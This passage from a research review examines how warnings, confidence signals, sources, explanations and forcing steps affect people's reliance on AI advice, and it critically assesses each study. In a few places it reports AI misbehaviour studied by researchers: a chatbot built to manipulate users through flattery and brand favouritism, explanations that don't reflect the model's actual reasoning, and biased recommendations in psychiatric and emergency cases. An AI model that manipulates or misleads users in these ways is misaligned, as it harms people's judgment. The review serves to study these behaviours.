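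Rowe offers no data for the argument, and some growth in trust is justified when a tool is improving. Experience can also lower trust, as it did for the students Hossain interviewed, who had all come across invented citations. Rowe's argument is strongest for errors that nobody reveals. Teachers could address those by planting errors in practice material and then showing students which ones they missed. Similar feedback helped people adjust to a bad assistant in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

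Hardly any researchers have checked weeks later whether a lesson still had an effect. One exception is Xiong's *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (2026), a trial with 480 students in 24 classes at vocational colleges in Chongqing, China. It also comes closest to measuring appropriate reliance. In four weekly 45-minute sessions, some classes learned a five-step procedure for career decisions, which included reviewing the evidence and comparing the alternatives. Students had written prompts for each step, which were gradually removed. Some classes also had an AI system to consult, so that Xiong could separate the effects of the procedure from those of the AI.

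After the prompts were removed, students who had trained with AI judged ten pieces of AI advice. Some of the advice was right, and the rest contained a factual error, overlooked a constraint, clashed with the person's values or relied on too little information. Students got credit for an item only if they treated the advice appropriately, reached a suitable final judgment and explained why, so a student who had simply become suspicious of AI would do badly. The trial also included a delayed test without AI.

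Xiong had collected all the data by May 2026 but registered the trial only at the end of August, so outsiders can't confirm that the main outcomes were fixed in advance. The public registry entry contains no results. Dropout may also complicate the comparison. Of the 120 students who learned the procedure with AI, 114 took the test on AI advice, compared with 103 of the 120 who had AI alone.

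## Warnings, confidence signals, sources and explanations

People have to remember a lesson until they need it, but chatbot makers can put help next to every answer, and many already do. ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes, AI search tools list their sources, and most chatbots explain their answers at length, though users can ignore all of these.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on adding warnings, confidence signals, sources and explanations to AI answers, with a focus on chatbots that answer for a company, hospital or public body. It distinguishes between whether users doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Nearly all the studies it found measured whether users acted on the answer, and few measured doubt or checking directly. So when an addition fails, it is often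 unclear whether people overlooked it or noticed it but couldn't do anything useful about it.

### Warnings

ChatGPT's standard warning reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a prominent version on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases by choosing between two conditions. They then read an argument for the other condition, presented as ChatGPT's, and could change their answers. They switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

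The title overstates the result. These students rejected about 85% of the advice even without a warning, so there was little overreliance for a warning to prevent. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval running from less than half to more than twice the odds of switching. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so neither switching nor staying was a mistake. The students had also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the advice, while people who bring a question to a chatbot usually haven't committed to an answer.

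Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated numbers from images, with advice from an LLM. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but it generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, probably because people also rejected more of the good advice. In some conditions, participants became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

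#### A fuller warning in advance

A one-line warning may be too short. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a longer one in two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Participants read a misleading article, generated with ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Some first read a passage about how AI picks up human biases and invents evidence. Participants then rated how far they agreed with claims like those in the article.

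The passage lowered general trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but it did not detectably reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's one-line disclaimer, tested in the first experiment, affected neither. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warned readers didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. The Estonian students who doubted ChatGPT's puzzle answers had a similar problem.

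In the second experiment, some participants read a correction after the article, with a summary of the main criticisms of the theory and a statement that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. This did reduce the article's influence (*d* = 0.36). The views of people who read both the warning and the correction were not detectably different from those of people who had never seen the misleading arguments.

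The evidence that corrections work and warnings don't is thin. The longer warning in the second experiment had an effect of *d* = 0.25, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .071), and the warning and the correction did not differ detectably (p = .41). A correction also requires someone to already know that the text is wrong. No group read sound AI arguments on the same subject, so it is unclear whether the warning would also lead people to dismiss good information.

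#### Warnings that say more about the risk

In an experiment with 500 American adults, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, 2026) compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a set of cards. Each card described one risk of LLMs, gave an example from a conversation about health and explained what was wrong with the answer. People who read the cards trusted LLMs less for health information (2.73 on a five-point scale, against 3.13 with the disclaimer). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use an LLM (3.85 with the cards, against 3.97 with the disclaimer, a difference that could be chance).

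Nobody in this experiment had to accept or reject an answer, so the drop in trust could have been appropriate or excessive. The cards made people favour LLMs less, compared with ordinary web search, for medical questions and for help with living with an impairment. They had no detectable effect on preferences for emotional companionship, for which people preferred LLMs throughout.

The cards seemed to raise the confidence of people who knew more about AI and lower the confidence of people who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking. But Zhou and colleagues measured AI knowledge with only two questions and ran 15 comparisons of this kind, so these differences need confirming.

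Most people may not need to be told that AI makes mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 70% said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents also marked the phrases they liked and disliked in sample notices. About four people liked "Verify the results" for each one who disliked it, compared with about 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". People who like an instruction may not follow it, though, and one respondent wanted to know "how they want us to double check".

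Telling people where an AI fails seems more useful than a general warning that it can fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of an AI's typical errors helped people catch those errors and rely on the AI more appropriately, across three kinds of task. This fits Chiang and Yin's result with a similarly specific warning. A hotel could add a note that its chatbot often gets cancellation deadlines wrong, but it may be reluctant to do so because organisations also want to promote their chatbots as reliable.

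### Confidence signals

Unlike a general warning, which is the same for every answer, a confidence signal can change from one answer to the next and so show users which ones they should check. The signal may be a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", a percentage, or shading on doubtful words.

Confidence signals help only if they separate right answers from wrong ones. If an AI gets 80 of 100 questions right and the user checks only the answers it marks as doubtful, the user will miss any of the 20 wrong answers that it doesn't mark.

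| Signal | Answers marked doubtful | Errors among them | Unmarked answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks errors fairly well | 30 | 16 | 94% |
| Marks answers at random | 30 | 6 | 80% |
| Shows "80% sure" on every answer | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The third signal is accurate on average, since 80% of the answers are right, but it doesn't show the user which ones to check. The random signal could do harm, because a user who doesn't check the 70 unmarked answers will miss 14 of the 20 errors.

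The wording of an AI's uncertainty also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on an LLM when it was wrong. An impersonal version, such as "there is uncertainty, but...", was less effective. Perhaps people read the impersonal version as a remark about the subject rather than the answer.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested three more detailed displays. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an LLM's answer, and half of the LLM's answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or open links before answering. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw individual words shaded red by the model's uncertainty. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

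People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked less on the web or through the links, perhaps because studying the diagram felt like checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The way the shading works suggests one reason. If the model gave a word a probability of *p*, the display shows its uncertainty as 1 − *p*. When the model produces a word in several pieces, the software first averages the logarithms of their probabilities. This measures how predictable the wording was. If the model could equally well have written "illness" or "disease", the word it chose would be red even in a true sentence. A popular misconception might have no shading at all, and a reader could easily assume it was correct.

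For the other two displays, the researchers asked the model to rate its own uncertainty. They wanted to test current methods as they are, including their frequent high confidence in wrong answers, so they didn't select answers with accurate ratings. The experiment therefore fairly tests what a company could have offered at the time, but it reveals little about what an accurate signal would do. The displays also differed in appearance and in how they calculated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain the differences in behaviour.

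Some evidence suggests that better confidence signals help. According to Blanchard and colleagues, experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found a systematic gap between how accurate LLMs are and how accurate people think they are. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the confidence expressed in the answers more closely matched the model's accuracy.

### Sources

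A link lets the user check an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both links and explanations. Their 308 American participants each answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each question too, and half of its answers were wrong. Each of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

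The last column below is a projection. It assumes that people would accept the same shares of right and wrong answers from an AI that was right 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct at the end | Correct at the end with a 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
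| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Links and explanation | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

With no links or explanation, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding links cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. The 6-point rise alone could be due to chance, but the links clearly affected right and wrong answers differently (p = .002). A good addition should lower acceptance of wrong answers and raise acceptance of right ones, and neither the general warnings nor the uncertainty displays had done both.

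Links alone gave the best results in the experiment, but might not with a better AI. On these figures, links with an explanation would do better once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, because accepting right answers would then matter more. Every figure in the last column is far below the 90% that people would have scored by accepting every answer. However, people would probably trust a better AI more.

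#### How often people open them

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants got the question right only 37% of the time if they opened at least one link, compared with 24% if they opened none. People chose whether to click, so the difference may not be due entirely to reading the sources.

These links were also unusually good. The pages all existed, were relevant and tended to be accurate, whereas chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the answer. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so a bad link could do more harm than no link to people who never click.

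People seem to click even less outside such experiments. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records and search pages collected in April 2025 to study AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with some search results. When a page had a summary, people clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because they appear for different kinds of searches than the pages without them.

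Chatbot users check references somewhat more often. In the user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people using ChatGPT hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, the highest rates of any system. Users were mostly very satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate.

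A low click rate isn't necessarily a problem. Opening the source to check how long a film lasts, for example, is seldom worth the effort. But the click records are hard to reconcile with what people say about their own checking. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 75% of those who gave a usable answer about checking said they check AI results at least sometimes. They may use a separate search, check only when something looks odd, or check less often than they think.

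#### Contradictions on the page

Users can catch some errors by reading the explanation, without opening a source. Theta wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether Brazil has two-thirds of South America's population, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

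Most people therefore accepted a wrong answer even when the same paragraph contained evidence against it. The contradictions were unplanned and appeared in only three questions, which may have been easier than the others. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This is worth trying, but none of Theta's correct answers contained a contradiction, so we don't know how many correct answers people would reject if a contradiction in the explanation were highlighted.

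### Explanations

In many experiments, explanations made people more likely to follow an AI whether it was right or wrong. Researchers had originally hoped that explanations would expose the AI's mistakes. For example, a bank clerk who can see why a program refused a loan might notice that it misread the applicant's income. Kim and colleagues review several possible reasons for this increased reliance. People may judge an explanation by how fluent it sounds instead of engaging with it, or they may take its presence as a sign that the system is trustworthy. Some errors are also invisible to anyone who doesn't know the subject.

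Most of that research was on older systems that sorted cases into categories, but LLMs produce explanations by default, in polished prose. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an explanation without links raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. The researchers conclude that explanations increase overreliance, but a simple comparison of the rates doesn't rule out chance as the cause of the rise for wrong answers, and the rise for right answers was larger. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports the same pattern.

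Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested AI explanations with 111 novice medical students in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. With so few students, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the correct explanations.

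#### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offered a way to understand these results. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the advice less work than solving the maze. On this account, people who ignore an explanation may have judged, often correctly, that reading it would take as much effort as doing the task themselves, so they aren't necessarily lazy or easily fooled.

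Mazes suit this kind of help well because finding a way through a large one can take minutes, but seeing whether a drawn route crosses a wall takes seconds. A paragraph about the history of a treaty, however, gives the reader more claims that may be false and no quick way to test them.

If this is right, people should do better with evidence they can inspect than with more text from the AI. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared the two by asking participants to judge AI-generated answers about documents with one of three aids: the full document, passages a search tool had picked from it, or an LLM's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages judged about as well as those with the full document, and faster. People with the LLM's explanations also decided quickly, but they relied on the explanations too much and were less accurate. Long answers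 seemed to make this worse.

Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. In Warren and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged factual claims with the help of an AI's verdict and could easily open the underlying evidence. They used the evidence throughout the experiment, but less often when the AI also gave a written explanation. They went back to it when the explanation seemed thin or flawed, which is sensible if people can recognize bad explanations. The researchers hid the sources of the evidence, and participants tried to guess how reliable it was, so AI tools that show evidence should probably name its sources.

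These people opened evidence far more often than Google users click on sources, but their whole task was to judge claims, which is not what someone looking up a recipe is trying to do.

#### Explanations that don't describe the model's reasoning

Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the same fact-checking experiment, distinguishes three qualities an explanation can have. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it coherent, *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and *useful* if it helps people with what they are trying to do. It can have one of these qualities without the others. The thesis covers three forms of explanation: highlighting the input words that mattered most to the model, explaining the answer in prose, and setting out reasoning step by step. Sun concludes that no single form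 or test of quality is enough for every task.

Many users assume that a plausible explanation is also faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine took its explanations to be at least partly faithful. Three others, all of whom knew a lot about LLMs, firmly rejected that idea. Researchers have often found that LLM explanations don't match the process behind the answer.

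An explanation can help someone check a single answer even if it isn't faithful, meaning that it doesn't show how the model reached that answer. To check a sum, for example, a person needs working they can follow and test, whether or not the model used it. Faithfulness matters more when people use an explanation to predict what the AI will do next. A manager who reads that a model rejected a job candidate for lack of experience will expect it to reject other inexperienced candidates too, and may be wrong if the model was responding to something else.

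#### Reasons that match the user's own

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied how appealing people find different reasons when there is no right answer. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. For example, someone who values friendship above achievement might have to choose between a friend's party and preparing for a presentation at work.

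| Advice | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Stay at home | A friendship lasts better if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

People most often wanted to consult the third advisor, which used their own values to argue for the option those values seemed to oppose. They may have welcomed a challenge from an advisor that understood what they cared about. People may also accept almost any conclusion more easily, even a false one, when the reasons are given in their own terms. The results fit both explanations, because the experiment recorded which advisor people would ask, not whether the advice changed their minds.

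The preference weakened when people chose advisors for new tasks without first seeing the replies. They also became less willing to use any of the three, choosing no advisor 12% of the time when the task was to give advice and 38% of the time when it was to act on their behalf.

It is also uncertain how often the third advisor really disagreed with the user. Park and colleagues used the questionnaire, rather than what the person would have decided, to work out which option each person should favour. Someone who values friendship may still think the presentation comes first this week, and would have chosen the third advisor because it agreed with them.

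## Interfaces that make users think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that users must complete before they can see or accept an AI's output, such as writing down their own answer. This makes it harder to ignore or skim than a warning, a link or an explanation.

### From checklists to AI advice

Medicine and aviation used such steps long before AI interfaces did. Many wrong diagnoses come from jumping to a conclusion rather than from lack of knowledge. A doctor who has seen heartburn all week may diagnose it again at a glance and miss a heart attack. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, say such bias is an important source of diagnostic error and is difficult to teach about.

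Hospitals can interrupt a doctor's decision with a checklist, a compulsory pause or a requirement to rule out one alternative first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical research in which such interruptions improved diagnosis more than lessons about bias did, and adapts the idea to AI advice.

One design makes users answer before showing them the AI's answer. The main benefit is that users can see where they disagree with the AI and check those answers. Suppose a user working alone gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, an AI gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two will disagree on 44 questions, including 12 of the AI's 20 errors. A user who focuses on those 44 will miss only the 8 errors that both made. But the AI is right in 32 of the 44 disagreements, so a user who always keeps their own answer will still get only 60 right.

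Another design makes users wait, which gives them time to form a view, though they may spend it on something else. A third hides the AI's answer until the user asks for it, partly because people can resist advice they didn't ask for. This does little to slow users who ask straight away. Shaw and Nave's participants also had to open the chat themselves, and those who did followed its wrong answers about four times in five.

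More demanding designs require users to examine the AI's answer, for example by explaining why it might be wrong, or to complete a partial solution.

### The first test with AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three designs on 199 Americans recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. For example, it might overlook the rice in a plate of rice, chicken and broccoli and suggest replacing the broccoli.

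Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. The table covers the first half of the task, finding the ingredient to replace. The third row is calculated from the first two.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
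| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by 16 percentage points (p = .003), but people using them still did far worse on these questions than people who had no AI. On the whole task, which included choosing the replacement, people followed wrong suggestions 26% of the time with a forcing step and 30% without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

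The forcing designs also did not raise scores overall, possibly because people used the AI's correct suggestions less often (third row). That five-point loss could be due to chance, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so even a small loss when it was right could cancel most of the gain when it was wrong. If these percentages held for other AI systems, a forcing step would raise scores only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, it would lower scores by about four points.

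The experiment can't show which of the three forcing designs works best. They did not differ detectably on any measure. Each participant tried two of nine designs, three of which the paper doesn't report, so only about 47 people tried each one.

#### Did people dislike the designs that worked?

This experiment provides mixed evidence of a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, though later papers often cite it for one. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but both differences could be due to chance.

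The stronger evidence is correlational. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less, like it less and find the task harder. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to the effort involved. Catching errors could also explain it, since someone who notices that the AI has overlooked a plate of rice has good reason to trust it less. In that case, some of the dislike would reflect good judgment, and a more comfortable design might not remove it.

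### Who gains from being made to think

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether their designs helped some people more than others by splitting participants into halves by need for cognition. Each cell below gives the figure without a forcing step, then with one.

| | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% (could be chance) |
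| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Got the whole task right when the AI was wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% (could be chance) |
| Got the whole task right, all questions | 44% → 43% (could be chance) | 25% → 21% (could be chance) |

They conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think, and warn that it could widen the gap between users. The worry is reasonable, because some people will use a compulsory 30-second pause to study the plate while others just wait. The people who most need help would then gain least, and an organisation that looked only at its average error rate wouldn't notice.

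The figures support this only weakly. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. The evidence for unequal benefits comes mostly from the third row, where one group gained 9 points and the other about 3. A significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. The six-point difference between the gains has a margin of error of about eight points either way, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors.

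Only people high in need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones. The others rated the two about the same. Perhaps people who were already inclined to think found the compulsory step irritating, or caught more errors and came to trust the AI less.

However, other studies suggest the same thing. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites research in which people high in need for cognition gained more from an explanation without a recommendation, which left them to draw their own conclusion. The paper treats this trait as a reason to adapt an AI's support to each user. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter steps for people low in need for cognition, since these people seemed to mind them less. This might help people who can spot errors but don't look for them, but it would do little for those who lack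 the knowledge to recognise them. A short personality questionnaire can't distinguish between the two groups.

### Questioning an AI's plan

A meal swap is a small decision with a best answer, but many LLM tools produce long documents, often after presenting a plan. A user who catches a mistake in the plan can avoid reading pages of text based on it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing steps help people find such mistakes.

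The 214 participants, in Britain and the United States, each reviewed an LLM's plan and draft for each of five writing jobs, such as analysing customer reviews of an app or tidying council meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a flawed step, a missing step or some irrelevant ones), which carried over into the draft. Participants first rated how ready the work was, then completed the step assigned to their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted feedback that accepted work containing an error as overreliance.

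| Group | People | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan |
| What-if | 50 | Pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Do the assumptions task, then the what-if task |

The assumptions group had the lowest overreliance and the what-if group the highest. The reported statistics imply a gap between them of at most about 19 points (p = .008). But neither group differed detectably from the control group, which had only clicked a button, and doing both tasks gave no detectable benefit either. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions question as the most effective, but these results are also consistent with the possibility that it had no effect and the what-if question increased overreliance.

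A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw results in two ways. The assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45), although it did better in the raw results. People also did better on the jobs with planted errors, although their raw scores on those jobs were worse. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally predicted wrong answers instead of right ones, in which case the assumptions question would have beaten the control. But the paper presents the figures as they stand, so the effect of the assumptions question remains uncertain until someone reruns the analysis.

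Dropout is another concern. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started almost equal in size, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If impatient people dropped out, those who remained would have been more careful on average. But the group that had to do both tasks lost hardly anyone, which is evidence against this explanation.

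Interviews with 12 other people give a better idea of how the assumptions question might help. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. After reading the question, they went back to a particular step and noticed that the AI had assumed it had information nobody had given it. Half the participants preferred the assumptions question overall, and four preferred the what-if question. One, who preferred neither, said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

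In the online experiment, people rated the two tasks together as more helpful than either one alone, even though they didn't spot more errors with both. A company that chose a design based on user ratings might therefore pick the longest one for no benefit. The assumptions question also required less thought because people could choose from assumptions an LLM had written, so someone could answer it almost as automatically as clicking "Proceed".

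Buçinca's experiment only tested making people answer first, wait or ask for the AI's view. No group had to say why the plan might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues say the experiment tested that instruction. This more direct instruction therefore has less support than its frequent mention suggests.

### Obstacles at every turn of a chat

People usually exchange several messages with a chatbot, so a step that forces them to think could appear with each exchange. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on general topics such as nuclear power. Each person wrote one paragraph alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with each of six chatbots with a deliberate obstacle. After each paragraph, they rated how strongly they felt it was their own.

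| Condition | What the user faced | Average sense of ownership (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | No obstacle | 2.00 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to keep the reply visible | 3.00 |
| User Echo | Write a tentative answer before the chatbot replies | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | Unlock the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 |
| Less is More | Get one sentence per reply | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words, and get back about half as many | 3.92 |
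| Elenchus | Get only questions, never answers | 4.25 |
| Writing alone | No AI | 4.71 |

All six obstacles increased people's sense of ownership, but also their workload and the time they took. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, and Think Multiplier added another 3.41 minutes. Every obstacle except User Echo, which made people answer first, also reliably improved recall. When people tried to reproduce their paragraphs at the end of the session, they scored 0.38 out of 1 for the one written with the ordinary chatbot and about 0.78 for the one written with Elenchus.

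On these measures, though, people writing short pieces did best with no AI at all. They wrote faster, on average, than with any of the six modified chatbots, felt more ownership and remembered the most (0.88). Chen and Gero did not score the quality of the paragraphs, so the AI may have improved them.

People also worked around the obstacles. One person padded prompts for Think Multiplier with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies to reach the minimum length. When the chatbot replied with only one sentence at a time, people adapted more usefully by splitting the job into smaller questions. They averaged about six messages, compared with two for the ordinary chatbot.

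Whether an obstacle helped depended partly on what the person wanted. One participant liked how Elenchus kept "giving directions on what you can think about". Another, who already had an argument and wanted facts to support it, found more questions frustrating. Holding down four keys took effort unrelated to the topic.

None of this tested whether people catch mistakes. The topics required no factual knowledge, and nobody planted errors in the replies. Remembering a paragraph shows that a person was involved in writing it, but they may remember a false claim just as well. Chen and Gero describe a closer test by Zhi and colleagues, in which people who began a task alone could think more critically than those who had an LLM from the start, if they had enough time.

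#### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

A milder design leaves the chatbot unchanged and shows people, as they write, how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) built an editor that does this. They first had 47 people write about a short story, and those who saw a complete AI answer tended to write text that was closer to it, even when they didn't copy it word for word. Four students then tried the editor while thinking aloud, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they had reused.

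A test with four people can show that users understand the display, but not that it changes what they accept. Similarity is also a poor measure of overreliance, because a student who copies a correct date will score high, while one who rewords a false claim may score low. In the study of 47 people, the researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so borrowing from them was not necessarily a mistake. The display could still help students who need to know how much of an essay is their own.

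### When forcing made no difference

*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a paper about decision support in depression care, noted that nobody had yet studied how forcing steps affect decisions in psychiatry. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) have since tested three of them on 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with advice from a biased AI. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three reduced the influence of the AI's bias, and that people low in need for cognition benefited least.

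Making users think before they accept an AI's output may work particularly poorly against bias. Slowing down helps only if users have something in front of them that reveals the error, such as a photograph of a meal showing rice that the AI missed. If the AI rates patients from one group as less dangerous than similar patients from another, a user considering a single patient can't see the bias, because the evidence is spread over many cases.

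De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested partial solutions, which leave the user to work out the rest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that people relied less on wrong answers with a partial solution than with no explanation, and least with the complete solution. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, in which explanations helped when they made checking easy. A person given only half a route has to solve the rest of the maze before finding out whether the AI's answer works.

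Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a forcing step in longer conversations. A chatbot helped 150 people plan a trip and prepare a presentation, and at set points it tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and gave warnings through a cartoon dog on the screen. Some participants only saw the warning, while others also had to write a response to it.

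| | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, plus a written response | 63.0% |

The plain warning reduced how often people followed the manipulative recommendations (p = .004). Adding a written response to the warning gave no detectable benefit, and that group's result could be due to chance. With only 30 people in each group, writing may have helped a little, done nothing or got in the way. Two other groups learned about the tricks beforehand, one of them with a forcing step, and neither did detectably better than the group with no warning.

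People rarely reported that anything was wrong, whether or not they had been warned. Four in five never flagged a manipulative message. Flattery was the tactic people followed most (77.0%), and they rarely flagged it (4.0%). The warning seems to have worked without making people better at naming what the chatbot was doing. It is less certain that the warning improved their judgment, because the result covers only recommendations they should have rejected.

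### Assistants that hold back the answer

Forcing steps put something between users and a recommendation. A designer can also change the recommendation itself so that users have to draw the conclusion themselves.

#### Questions

Danry and colleagues (2023) had an AI present its assessment of an argument as a question. Instead of explaining that one recovery doesn't prove a diet works, such a system might ask, "If one person recovered on this diet, does it follow that the diet cured them?" Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that questions improved people's judgments more than ordinary explanations or no feedback did. The question directs users to the weak point but lets them decide, which is more specific than telling them to think carefully.

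However, an AI can ask a good question only if it has correctly identified the argument's weak point. If it misinterprets the argument, it will ask about the wrong thing, and the user may come away reassured. Elenchus also asked questions and did best of the six obstacles for ownership and recall, but people who wanted information found it frustrating. Questions are probably more helpful for judging an argument than for looking up a fact.

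#### Evidence for and against

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that decision aids should present the evidence for and against each option the user is considering, instead of recommending one. A doctor who suspected pneumonia, for example, could ask what in the scan supports that diagnosis and what counts against it. Miller's paper did not test the idea in an experiment, but its appeal is that the user sees no verdict to copy and has to weigh the evidence to finish the task.

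An experiment on emergency calls gives some support to designs in which the AI provides information without recommending a decision. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

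That is a better result than Vejandla and colleagues got from forcing steps with a biased AI, although the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. People may have kept their unbiased decisions simply because they ignored the flags. Ignoring the AI is fine when people already decide well unaided, but then it can't help them when they make mistakes. A flag is also less than Miller had in mind, since it doesn't set out both sides.

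#### Critiques beside the output

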